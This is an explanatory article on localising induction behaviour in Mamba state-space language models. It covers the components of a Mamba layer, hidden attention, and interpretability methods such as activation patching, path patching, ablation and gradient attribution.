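# Localising induction behaviour to specific components in state-space language models

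## Induction in language models and the parts of a Mamba layer

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Some of its predictions rely on facts it learned in training, such as that "Obama" is likely to follow "Barack" in almost any text. Others rely on what appeared earlier in the text it is reading. If a story opens with a Mrs Plumtree, "Plumtree" is a good guess the next time "Mrs" appears, even if the name was rare in the training data. Researchers call this ability to use earlier text in-context learning. Its simplest form is induction behaviour, which means predicting B after A because "A B" appeared earlier in the context.

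Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain such behaviour by the computations inside the network. Most of it concerns transformers, the dominant design for language models, in which units called attention heads compare the current token with all the earlier ones. Researchers have traced induction in transformers to pairs of these heads. A state-space model (SSM) has no attention heads. It carries a fixed-size state from token to token and keeps no copy of the earlier tokens themselves. The best-known SSM language model, Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023), also shows induction behaviour, so something other than attention heads must produce it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists how far findings about transformers carry over to other designs as an open problem.

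### Induction behaviour

Induction is hard to measure in ordinary prose. A model that completes a second "Harry" with "Potter" may have picked up the pair from the previous page or stored it in its weights during training, and the output looks the same in both cases. To avoid this ambiguity, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, drew tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeated the resulting sequence three times. In a sequence such as "lamp seven violet cord … lamp", only the earlier pair makes "seven" the likely next token, since no memorised fact favours it.

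Below, A1 is the first A ("lamp"), B1 is the B that follows it ("seven"), and A2 is the second A, after which a model with induction behaviour predicts B. B1+1 is the position just after B1, where "violet" appears.

Random tokens rule out memorised pairs, but not every shortcut. A model could raise the probability of every token already in the context without tracking which token followed which. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a context of 100 different tokens, this would raise the probability of the right answer from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 100. A good test therefore compares B with the other tokens in the same context as well as with chance. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) raised a related concern that, in natural text, a component can seem to do induction when it only picks out earlier tokens that would plausibly fit next.

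Induction behaviour is defined by a model's outputs, so two networks can share it while computing it in different ways. The field's vocabulary can obscure this. Gu and Dao trained small models on a task they call "Induction Heads", after the transformer component. The models had two layers and trained on sequences of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 16. Mamba scored perfectly at every length up to 1,048,576 tokens, about 4,000 times the training length. No other design held up beyond twice the training length, although memory limits kept the attention models from running past 16,384 tokens. The result firmly establishes that Mamba can show induction behaviour, but Mamba has no attention heads and so cannot contain induction heads.

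### The transformer circuit

At every token position, a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that starts as a code for the token itself. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, through which later layers can pick up ("read") what earlier layers add ("write").

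An attention head moves information from one position to another. It computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at each position up to and including the current one. It scores each position by how well its key vector matches the query vector, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then sums the value vectors in proportion to these weights and writes the result at the current position. A head attends to a position when it gives that position a large weight.

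Induction poses an awkward problem for a single head. At A2 the natural match is A1, since both hold the same token, but the token to copy sits one place further on, at B1. The score for B1 depends only on the vectors at A2 and at B1, and the code for "seven" contains nothing about the "lamp" in front of it. The solution that Elhage and colleagues found in a two-layer transformer uses a pair of heads:

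1. A *previous-token head* in the first layer attends, at every position, to the position before. At B1 it writes a record that amounts to "preceded by A".
2. An *induction head* in the second layer forms its query vector at A2 from the token A. Its key vector at B1 comes from the record that the previous-token head left there, so the two match and the head attends to B1.
3. The induction head copies. What it writes at A2 raises the score of B as the next token.

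An induction head's key vectors describe the preceding token, so a head searching for A attends to B, the token that follows it. In the model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, the previous-token head was the only first-layer head that contributed notably to the second layer's key vectors. One-layer transformers never developed induction heads.

To test the shift another way, Olsson and colleagues altered the transformer so that each head could blend a token's key vector with that of the token before it, in a learned proportion. This builds the shift into the head and makes the previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training. The result matters for Mamba because a Mamba layer also blends neighbouring tokens before it passes them to its long-range memory.

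The evidence for this circuit is strong in small transformers, where Olsson and colleagues removed heads one by one and saw in-context learning decline. For their largest models they had only correlations. Later work has partly filled this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance level at predicting synthetic sequences, while zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. A model of 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, so other components must contribute to its predictions. The circuit also has a compact form in the weights. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on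 a minimal task, proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space, and found that three of them account for the appearance of the induction head.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head in a transformer by two conditions. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching), and its output raises the score of the token it attends to (copying). In practice, heads meet these conditions to varying degrees. The definition does not apply to Mamba because the first condition concerns an attention pattern, which a Mamba layer does not compute.

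### One token through a Mamba layer

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compares a transformer with Mamba-130M, which has 130 million parameters, 24 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers per position. Mamba has a residual stream just as a transformer does, but instead of separate layers for attention and for processing each token in place, it repeats one kind of layer that does both.

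Call the residual stream at position t, after a routine rescaling, rₜ. The layer begins with the **input projection**, which multiplies rₜ by two learned matrices, P and G:

uₜ = P rₜ  and  zₜ = G rₜ

Both results are twice as wide as the residual stream, so each has 1,536 numbers in Mamba-130M. Each position in uₜ is a channel. The layer keeps zₜ on a side branch until the end.

Next comes the **short convolution**, which mixes each token with the few before it:

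vₜ = k₀uₜ + k₁uₜ₋₁ + k₂uₜ₋₂ + k₃uₜ₋₃

Each channel has its own four weights, k₀ to k₃ (plus a constant, omitted here), and channels don't affect each other at this step. If k₁ is large in some channel and the other three weights are small, that channel mainly carries the previous token's value. The layer then applies a nonlinear function called **SiLU**, giving xₜ = SiLU(vₜ), where SiLU(v) = v / (1 + e⁻ᵛ). SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero.

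The **state update** is the heart of the layer. Each channel has its own small memory, the SSM state hₜ, which is a list of N numbers:

hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

xₜ is the single number that the channel holds at position t. Aₜ is a diagonal matrix with N numbers between 0 and 1 on its diagonal, each giving the fraction of one entry of the old state that is kept. Bₜ is a list of N numbers that set how strongly xₜ enters each entry of the state. Aₜ and Bₜ are unrelated to the tokens A and B. In what follows, A or B with a subscript t or s is a matrix or a vector, and A1, B1 and A2 are token positions.

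What sets Mamba apart from earlier state-space models is that Aₜ and Bₜ change with the input. Three formulas produce them:

Δₜ = softplus(a weighted sum of all channels of xₜ, plus a constant)

Aₜ = exp(Δₜ a)  and  Bₜ = Δₜ bₜ

The step size Δₜ is one positive number per channel, and softplus(q) = log(1 + e^q) is what keeps it positive. The N numbers in a are negative and stay the same for every input once training ends. The vector bₜ is a learned linear function of xₜ. (Gu and Dao's paper has a slightly longer formula for Bₜ; later analyses use this product.) A large step size wipes most of the old state and writes the new input strongly. A small one leaves the state nearly as it was. Gu and Dao prove that in the simplest case, with one number per state and their longer formula, the update becomes

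hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ xₜ

with gₜ between 0 and 1, which is the gate of a classical recurrent network. At gₜ = 1 the new input replaces the memory; at gₜ = 0 the layer ignores the token.

The **readout** turns the state back into one number per channel:

yₜ = Cₜ hₜ + d xₜ

Cₜ, like bₜ, is a learned linear function of xₜ. Its N numbers determine which entries of the state contribute to the output at this position. The term d xₜ carries the current input to the output without going through the state.

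Two steps remain. The **gate** multiplies yₜ, channel by channel, by SiLU(zₜ), the side branch from the start of the layer, and so turns each channel up or down according to the current token. The **output projection** multiplies the result by a learned matrix O, which brings it back to 768 numbers, and the layer adds these to the residual stream:

new residual stream = old residual stream + O (yₜ × SiLU(zₜ))

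Only two of these parts carry information from one token position to another: the short convolution, over at most three positions, and the SSM state, over any distance. Wang and colleagues make the same division between local and long-range mixing. The other parts work on one position at a time, so the gate can amplify or suppress information already at a position but cannot bring it in from another. Gu and Dao tested this on a related task, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random distances. A Mamba block with gating but an older SSM, whose A and B do not depend on the input, reached 56.4 percent accuracy. The input-dependent SSM without gating reached 97.0 percent, and the full Mamba layer reached 99.8 percent.

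Each convolution in Mamba-130M reaches three tokens back, so a stack of 24 reaches at most 72. If A2 comes more than about 75 tokens after A1, information about the pair must therefore pass through an SSM state in at least one layer.

### Hidden attention

The state looks like a black box into which tokens vanish one after another. Because the update only ever multiplies and adds, however, one can undo the mixing on paper. Put the formula for hₜ₋₁ into the formula for hₜ:

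hₜ = Aₜ (Aₜ₋₁ hₜ₋₂ + Bₜ₋₁ xₜ₋₁) + Bₜ xₜ = Aₜ Aₜ₋₁ hₜ₋₂ + Aₜ Bₜ₋₁ xₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

Repeating the substitution back to the start of the text, where the state is zero, leaves a sum with one term for each input so far. Multiplying by Cₜ then gives the output (without the shortcut term) as

yₜ = the sum, over all positions s up to t, of αₜₛ xₛ

αₜₛ = Cₜ (Aₜ Aₜ₋₁ … Aₛ₊₁) Bₛ

Like an attention head, the layer outputs at position t a weighted sum of the inputs at all positions up to t, where αₜₛ is the weight of position s. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) derives this form for Mamba and calls the matrix of these weights a hidden attention matrix. Cₜ, which depends on the reading position t, acts as the query vector, while Bₛ, which depends on the writing position s, acts as the key vector and xₛ as the value.

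Unlike standard attention, a Mamba layer has no softmax, so its weights need not add up to one and can be negative. Each weight also includes a product between Cₜ and Bₛ, with one factor for every token in between, that has no counterpart in a standard attention head. If 99 percent of the state survives each token, about 37 percent is left after 100 tokens; at 99.9 percent, about 90 percent is left. An attention head at A2 can match B1 equally well whatever lies between them. A Mamba layer can do so only if the intervening tokens have small step sizes, and its fixed-size state must hold anything it retrieves along with all the other information worth keeping.

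These matrices can also be misleading when read as attention patterns. The weight αₜₛ applies to xₛ, the output of the short convolution, which already blends the tokens at positions s−3 to s. The hidden attention matrix alone therefore doesn't show whether a large weight on B1+1 means that the layer retrieves "violet" or that it retrieves "seven", which the convolution has moved one position later.

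A Mamba layer also has far more matrices than an attention layer, because every channel has its own. Ali and colleagues compare two similar small image models, one with 384 channels per Mamba layer and one with 3 attention heads per layer, and estimate that the difference is generally about three orders of magnitude. They also point out that all channels of a layer share the same Cₜ and bₛ. The channels differ only in their step sizes and in the fixed numbers a, so the matrices are less varied than their number implies.

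### Channels and heads

*Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) introduces Mamba-2, a successor designed to run faster on graphics processors, in which channels share more parameters. In the original model, now usually called Mamba-1, every channel has its own step size and its own set of N survival rates. Mamba-2 groups channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels. All channels in a head share one step size and a single survival rate, so the head's whole memory fades at one speed. This makes the model slightly less flexible but allows a much larger state. The state is still small compared with the network. In the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model examined in *StateX* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the states of all layers together hold about 25 million numbers.

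Mamba-2 also computes Δ, B and C in the same projection as the SSM's input, at the start of the layer, whereas Mamba-1 derives them from xₜ after the convolution. The state update and readout have the same form in both versions.

A Mamba-2 head is not an attention head. In the standard transformer each head has its own query and key vectors, so one head can search for a matching token while its neighbour looks at the start of the sentence. The heads of a Mamba-2 layer all use the same B and C, unless the designer splits them into several groups. Since the survival rate is now a single number per head, the hidden attention weight falls apart into simple factors:

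αₜₛ = (Cₜ · bₛ) × Δₛ × (the product of the survival rates from s+1 to t)

The first factor measures how well the reading position matches the writing position, and it is identical for every head in the layer. Heads can still differ in what they store, how strongly they write it and how long they keep it. If an experiment finds that one Mamba-2 head matters for induction and its neighbours do not, the reason cannot be that this head has its own matching rule, as a transformer head does.

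### The candidate components

A component here is any part of the network that a researcher can alter while the rest runs as usual, for example by replacing its values with values from a run on different text. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) identify such components throughout the layer: its input, the result of the input projection, the convolution, the input to the SSM, the state after a given token, the side branch and the final output. They also split the convolution into four slices, one for each relative position from −3 to 0, so that they can alter the previous token's contribution without changing the current token's. The table lists the candidate components from coarse to fine, with the number of each in Mamba-130M.

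| Component | What it covers | Number in Mamba-130M |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | Everything the layer adds to the residual stream | 24 |
| Short convolution | Mixing over four neighbouring positions | 24, with four slices each |
| SSM state | The layer's memory after a given token | 24 at each token position |
| Δ, B and C | How strongly a token enters the state, and how the layer reads it out | One set per layer and position |
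| Gate | Scaling of each channel by the current token | 24 |
| Head | A bundle of channels with one step size | None (24 per layer in a Mamba-2 of equal width with heads of 64 channels) |
| Channel | One of the parallel tracks through convolution, state and gate | 1,536 per layer, 36,864 in all |

The candidate components overlap, which makes experiments harder to interpret. In Mamba-1 the convolution feeds xₜ, which in turn feeds Δₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ, so changing the convolution's input also changes the state, as Ensign and Garriga-Alonso note of their own interventions. A layer may also matter even if it moves no information between tokens, because it also transforms the representation at each position. Finding that induction in Mamba-130M depends on a particular layer narrows the search from 36,864 channels to 1,536, but does not show whether the convolution, the state or the gate is responsible.

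Localising induction requires identifying the token position as well as the component, because each component acts at every token. It matters a great deal whether a layer contributes at B1, where the pair is first complete, at B1+1, where the convolution may have carried it, or at A2, where the model must make the prediction.

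## Activation patching and layer sweeps in a recurrent model

Localising a behaviour means finding which parts of a network matter for it. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) separates this from explaining what those parts compute. A researcher can establish that one layer of Mamba matters for induction without knowing how it works. The paper also treats the choice of inputs as part of the behaviour. A layer that matters for repeated random tokens may not matter for repeated names in a story, so a claim such as "this layer carries induction" holds only for the kind of input tested.

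If induction behaviour is localised to one layer, changing that layer's values should change the behaviour, and changing everything else should not affect it. Observing the layer's activity cannot test either prediction, because a layer may respond strongly to the pair "A B" even if nothing later in the network uses the response. Researchers therefore intervene on the layer and measure the effect on the output.

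### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect. For induction, the clean input can be "lamp seven violet cord … lamp", and the corrupted input can be the same sequence with another token in place of B: "lamp nine violet cord … lamp". In general form these are [A][B]…[A] and [A][B′]…[A]. A model with induction behaviour predicts "seven" after the first and "nine" after the second. The experiment then takes three runs:

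1. Run the model on the clean input and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but overwrite one internal value (say, the output of layer 10 at position B1+1) with the value saved from the clean run. Everything downstream recomputes as usual.

If the third run moves the prediction from "nine" back towards "seven", the overwritten value carried information about B that the rest of the network uses.

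The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the difference here is the logit of "seven" minus the logit of "nine". Researchers rescale it so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean run:

normalised logit difference = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 5 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 3.5 in the patched run. The score is (3.5 + 1) / (5 + 1) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, so the patch closed three quarters of the gap. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1. On prompts that the model gets wrong even without corruption, the plain formula gives higher scores to patches that make the answer worse. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso avoid this by dividing by the absolute value of the denominator.

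A layer sweep repeats the third run for each layer, and often for each token position within each layer. With 24 layers and 50 positions, that takes 1,200 patched runs. The resulting map of scores shows which layers and positions are important.

The patching map can reveal only components whose activations differ between the clean and corrupted runs. If the corrupted input changes only B, a component that only recognises the repeated A has the same activation in both runs, so patching it has no effect even if induction depends on it. To find the components that handle the key, a researcher has to corrupt the first A instead, giving [A′][B]…[A].

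The choice of which tokens to corrupt can greatly change which components patching finds. Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, using indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work on the transformer GPT-2 small had identified three attention heads, the name movers, that copy the right name to the output. Patching missed most of these heads when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", but almost every variant of the method found all three when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead.

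### Sufficiency and necessity

Denoising restores a clean value in a corrupted run to test whether that value is *sufficient* to bring the behaviour back. Noising inserts a corrupted value in a clean run to test whether the clean value is *necessary* for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two tests are not symmetric and use logic gates to show why.

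Suppose two layers both carry B to A2 and either one is enough (an OR gate). Denoising finds both, because restoring either layer brings "seven" back. Noising one layer at a time finds neither, because the other layer still carries B and the output doesn't change.

An AND gate gives the opposite result. Suppose the clean input is "lamp seven … lamp" and the corrupted input replaces both members of the pair, as in "door nine … lamp". Restoring only the key gives "lamp nine", and the model answers "nine". Restoring only the value gives "door seven", which leaves "lamp" with no earlier match. Neither patch is sufficient, though corrupting either token in the clean run would ruin the answer. Induction needs a key and a value together, so both kinds of gate can turn up in the same experiment.

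The two tests also give different numbers in practice. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, a 2026 paper on Mamba, scores sets of activation dimensions by replacing them with values from another input and by setting them to zero. Its best sets scored 0.72 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency.

A high sufficiency score can also mislead, because a value saved from the clean run at layer 17 reflects clean versions of everything in layers 0 to 16. Restoring the entire residual stream at A2 after the final layer, for example, always scores 1, regardless of where the model found B. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Weight Patching* that single components may look important because they gather or amplify signals that other components produced. They instead transplant a component's weights, rather than its activations, from a second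 model of the same design that has been trained to show the ability more strongly, and they applied this method to instruction following in transformers. For induction in Mamba, the easier safeguard is to combine both directions of patching with the path-specific tests described below.

### Metrics and corruptions

Zhang and Nanda ran the same localisation experiments with different metrics and corruptions, and found that the conclusions depended on these choices. Probability, the most intuitive metric, did poorly at finding components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads on the IOI task. In the corrupted run, the average probability of the right name was 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. A head counted as important only if patching it lowered the probability by at least 0.027. One of the two heads missed this cut-off, but the logit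 difference metric detected it easily.

Probability also exaggerates some effects and understates others. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is cruder still, since it doesn't change when a component closes most of the gap but the top answer stays the same.

Damage to the model can also look like recovery when measured by logit difference. In the worked example, a patch that disrupted the computation and left "seven" and "nine" with equal logits would give a difference of 0 and a score of (0 + 1) / 6, or about 0.17, without restoring any information about B. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits.

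A popular early corruption method added random noise to the vectors that represent key tokens. In the larger transformer GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16 on a factual-recall task. Swapping in a similar token ("The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower") made the peak two to five times lower. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into conditions it never met in training, and the name-mover heads provide some evidence for this. On clean IOI prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Token replacement kept that pattern, with the two names exchanged, whereas noise left the attention split 0.26 to 0.21 between them. Induction tests with random tokens avoid this problem because replacing one random token with another gives an input as ordinary as the original.

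Zhang and Nanda also tested sliding windows, which patch several neighbouring layers at once. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. A window can reveal a joint computation that no single layer performs, but it can also make a weak, spread-out effect look sharply localised. They recommend trying single layers first. Both main studies of information flow in Mamba, discussed below, rely on windows of nine or ten layers.

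### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution to test which behaviours depend on it. Zero ablation sets the component's value to zero, mean ablation sets it to an average over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the value from another input, which is the same as noising.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. Let a component have the value a on the clean input and a′ on its counterpart, with midpoint m = (a + a′)/2. Setting the component to v amounts to a dose

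λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The clean value has λ = +1, the counterpart's value has λ = −1, and λ = 0 removes exactly the difference between them. For a component with a = 4 and a′ = 2, resampling from the counterpart gives λ = −1. Mean ablation gives λ = 0.2 if the dataset average is 3.2, and zero ablation gives λ = −3, far past the counterpart's value. A component can therefore look unimportant under one ablation and essential under another only because the ablations set different values of λ.

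Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching between matched inputs to zeroing activations, because zero usually has no special meaning inside a network. The SSM state is a partial exception because it starts at zero, so zeroing it at some token is like restarting that layer's memory from there. But this also erases stored information unrelated to induction, and later layers receive input that would rarely occur so late in a text. A drop in performance after zero ablation shows that the layer does something useful at that point, which may or may not be induction.

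### Backup components

The effect of removing a component can also understate its importance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three name movers in GPT-2 small reduces the margin between the right name and the wrong one from 2.57 by only 0.28. Eight other heads, the backup name movers, make up for most of the loss. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals. A sweep that removed one head at a time would therefore underrate all of them.

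Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can receive identical scores under any method that scores components one at a time in the intact model. They instead measure each candidate's ablation effect twice, once with the main components present and once with them removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. This method scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

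Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backups "switch on". They studied how four transformers judge statements true or false, and varied the strength of their intervention on the one or two neurons that carry most of the judgement. If a backup activates only when the main signal fails, its contribution should stay flat and then jump as the intervention gets stronger. For 68 of 81 later components, the contribution instead changed roughly linearly with intervention strength. Of these, 52 had been opposing the main signal, and their opposition weakened as the signal did. The researchers argue that apparent repair is often this weakening of existing opposition. Seven of the ten heads they tested on the IOI task followed the same pattern.

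Either way, a small drop after a single ablation is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Both studies used transformers, so how much compensation happens in Mamba is an open question, but a sweep that ablates one layer at a time is open to the same error. Heimersheim and Nanda note, however, that backups tend to recover only part of the loss, about 70 percent in one well-known case, and the rest is usually still visible.

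### Path patching

Suppose layer 17 uses something that layer 5 computes. Ordinary patching of layer 5 measures its total effect on the output, which includes the change caused by layer 17 recomputing with the altered input. Layer 5's direct effect is the part that reaches the output through the residual stream without passing through any later layer. Path patching separates the two by giving the sending component its corrupted value, letting the change travel only along chosen paths, and holding everything else at its clean value.

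Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make this exact by writing out every route. In a two-layer network with a residual stream, where f₀ and f₁ are the two layers, the output is

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each route from input to output. Feeding the corrupted input to only the innermost x, and the clean input to the other three, tests whether the second layer depends on the first. If certain routes are unimportant, corrupting them all at once should not change the output.

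They tried this on the induction heads of a small two-layer transformer reading ordinary web text. In the standard account, an induction head gets its key vectors from the previous-token head and its query and value vectors directly from the tokens. With only these three routes intact, the account explained 28.2 percent of what the induction heads contributed, where 0 percent would be no better than assuming that the heads do nothing. Letting the other first-layer heads pass on information about the tokens involved raised this to 48.6 percent. The measure is strict, since it counts errors in either direction at every token. Still, the result is a reason for caution with Mamba, because a correct outline of a mechanism can leave half of a component's effect unexplained.

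Wang and colleagues extend path patching to Mamba's states. For each layer in turn, they take the state just before A2, which holds whatever the layer has kept from the earlier text, and replace it with its value on [A][B′]…[A]. They let the change reach the output by any route except through the SSM states of other layers. Without that restriction, a state that only feeds a later layer's memory could score as highly as the memory that supplies the answer. The effect is largest at layer 17, so they then patch the convolution's output there at each earlier position, followed by the convolution's inputs at the position that matters.

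### Gradient approximations

Exact patching takes one run for each component or connection, and connections multiply fast. *Beyond Patching*, a November 2026 paper, puts the count for GPT-2 small at about 10,000. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patch the connection, or edge, from layer i to layer j in Mamba by changing only what layer j receives:

patched inputⱼ = inputⱼ − outputᵢ + corrupted outputᵢ

Their 48-layer model has 1,225 such edges, counting the initial token embeddings and the final output as endpoints alongside the layers. With separate edges for each of 20 token positions, it has 24,500.

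Edge attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from calculus. In the form that *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for localisation methods, gives, the score of the edge from u to v is

(a′ᵤ − aᵤ) × (slope of the metric with respect to v's input)

where aᵤ and a′ᵤ are the clean and corrupted outputs of u. (Both factors are vectors, and × stands for their dot product.) One backward pass through the network yields the slopes for all edges at once.

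The estimate fails where the metric is flat. Suppose the metric rises one-for-one with a component's value up to 1 and then levels off, and the component's value is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching in the corrupted value lowers the metric by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. The integrated-gradients version averages the slope at several points between the clean and corrupted values. Here the slope is 1 over a third of that range and 0 over the rest, so the average is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change of −3 gives the correct answer of −1. Relevance patching, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes, keeps the product but replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer, and it needs only one backward pass.

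Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used the integrated version on IOI prompts to rank the edges in Mamba, then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that kept accuracy at 85 percent. To score each token position separately, they stopped summing over positions. For the version without positions, they also ran exact tests, removing edges one at a time, including edges to parts inside each layer such as single slices of the convolution. The final circuit reached 88 percent accuracy on new prompts. It is sensible to shortlist edges with the gradient and check them with exact patching, but the check has to cover the whole circuit, because accurate estimates for isolated components do not guarantee that the circuit built from them behaves like the model (*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, 2026).

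### What recurrence changes

In a transformer, a researcher can replace the key and value vectors of one earlier token without changing those of the others. In a Mamba layer, patching the state at position t replaces everything the layer has stored so far.

The effect of such a patch within its own layer is easy to calculate. Let eₜ be the difference between the inserted state and the original one. The survival rates, the later writes and the readout all depend on the layer's input and not on its state, so the patch leaves them unchanged. At a later position s, the difference has become

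eₛ = Aₛ Aₛ₋₁ … Aₜ₊₁ eₜ

and it shifts the readout by Cₛ eₛ. The inserted memory fades at the same rate as the original would have, and shows up in the output only if position s reads the entries where the two differ.

The first position at which patching a layer's state changes the prediction is where the information entered that state. For example, suppose a layer stores "seven" at B1+1, and we insert the state from the "nine" run into the clean run at successive positions. Patching at B1 has little effect, because the layer still stores "seven" one step later. Patching at any position from B1+1 up to A2 replaces the stored "seven" with "nine" and changes the prediction. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ran this sweep over every layer and position in their IOI study, in which layer 39 stood out.

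Patching the layer's *input* at position t replaces a single write and leaves the rest of the memory alone, but only approximately, because the convolution also spreads that input over the next three positions. Patching the convolution's output xₜ confines the change to one write, but in Mamba-1 this value also sets the step size, so the patch may change how much of the old memory survives as well as what the layer adds to it.

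| Value patched at position t | What it replaces in a Mamba-1 layer |
|---|---|
| SSM state hₜ | Everything the layer has remembered up to t |
| Layer input | The token's contribution to the writes from t to t+3, and the gate at t |
| Convolution output xₜ | One write, with its step size, and the readout at t |
| One slice of the convolution | One neighbouring token's contribution to xₜ |
| Layer output | What the layer adds to the residual stream at t |

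Ensign and Garriga-Alonso use the overlap between convolution and state. They give a layer's convolution corrupted input at every position, which blocks both of the layer's routes for moving task-relevant information between tokens. They start with all layers blocked, then repeatedly unblock whichever layer improves accuracy most, until accuracy reaches about 90 percent. This yields a small set of layers that can do the task together. However, the procedure blocks only information that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, and other sets of layers might do just as well because each choice depends on the ones before it.

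One can patch on either side of the convolution to separate its effect from the state's. In small models trained on recall tasks, *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) corrupts the key and then restores the convolution's output layer by layer to see where information about the key returns. Patching a single slice of the convolution, which covers one token offset, gives finer detail. If information about B enters a layer's state at B1+1, either an earlier layer or this layer's own convolution may have moved it there. The slice for the current token (offset 0) should matter at B1+1 if an earlier layer moved it, and the slice for the previous token (offset −1) should matter if the convolution did. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used this test on names. They also found that in their model, Mamba-370M, the slice for offset −3 is always zero, probably because of a bug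 in the training code, so its convolutions reach back two tokens instead of three.

### Patching factual recall in Mamba

The first major test of these tools on Mamba, reported in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, concerned facts learned in training. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) gave the 2.8-billion-parameter model prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", and corrupted them by replacing the subject, in this case with "Pelé". For each of 400 facts, they restored clean values in the corrupted run and measured the probability of the clean prompt's answer ("basketball"), scaled like the normalised logit difference.

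Activation patching carried over well from transformers to Mamba. Restoring the residual stream had strong effects at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers, the same two sites as in transformers. Within the Mamba layer, the SSM's output mattered only at the second site, much like attention in a transformer, but no component specialised in the first site, whereas in transformers the MLPs do. For these within-layer measurements, Sharma and colleagues patched ten layers at a time and used probability as their only metric. Given Zhang and Nanda's results, the broad regions are more trustworthy than the exact shape of the peaks.

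Sharma and colleagues also had to adapt path-specific tests. They restored the residual stream at one token while keeping that token's SSM outputs at their corrupted values, then compared the result with an ordinary patch. The difference measures how much of the effect passes through the SSM. Blocking the SSM this way at the last token of the prompt sharply reduced the effect in layers 47 to 50.

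Attention knock-out did not carry over from transformers to Mamba. In a transformer, a researcher can set one attention score to minus infinity so that a head at token q gets nothing from token k. With the hidden attention matrices that Ali and colleagues derived for Mamba, the equivalent is to subtract the term αqₖxₖ from the layer's output at q. When Sharma and colleagues tried this on copying and factual tasks, the model could often still refer to the blocked token, because the convolution had already mixed token k into the inputs at k+1, k+2 and k+3, and the terms for those positions remained. Token k's share of those terms is hard to remove because the layer applies the nonlinear SiLU function after the convolution, so the contributions no longer separate into a sum.

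They settled for a less precise method, replacing the convolution's input at the chosen token with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, in ten neighbouring layers at once. This hides the token from *all* later positions. Blocking the subject in layers 43 to 48 markedly lowered the probability of the right answer, which fits with the patching results. But tokens between the subject and the end of the prompt also lose the information, so the method cannot show that the last token gets it directly from the subject.

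### Cutting links between tokens

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) set chosen entries of the hidden attention matrix to zero, so that position t receives nothing from xₛ in that layer while other positions still receive information from it. They applied this to nine layers at a time in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, using 672 factual prompts that every model in their main comparison answered correctly.

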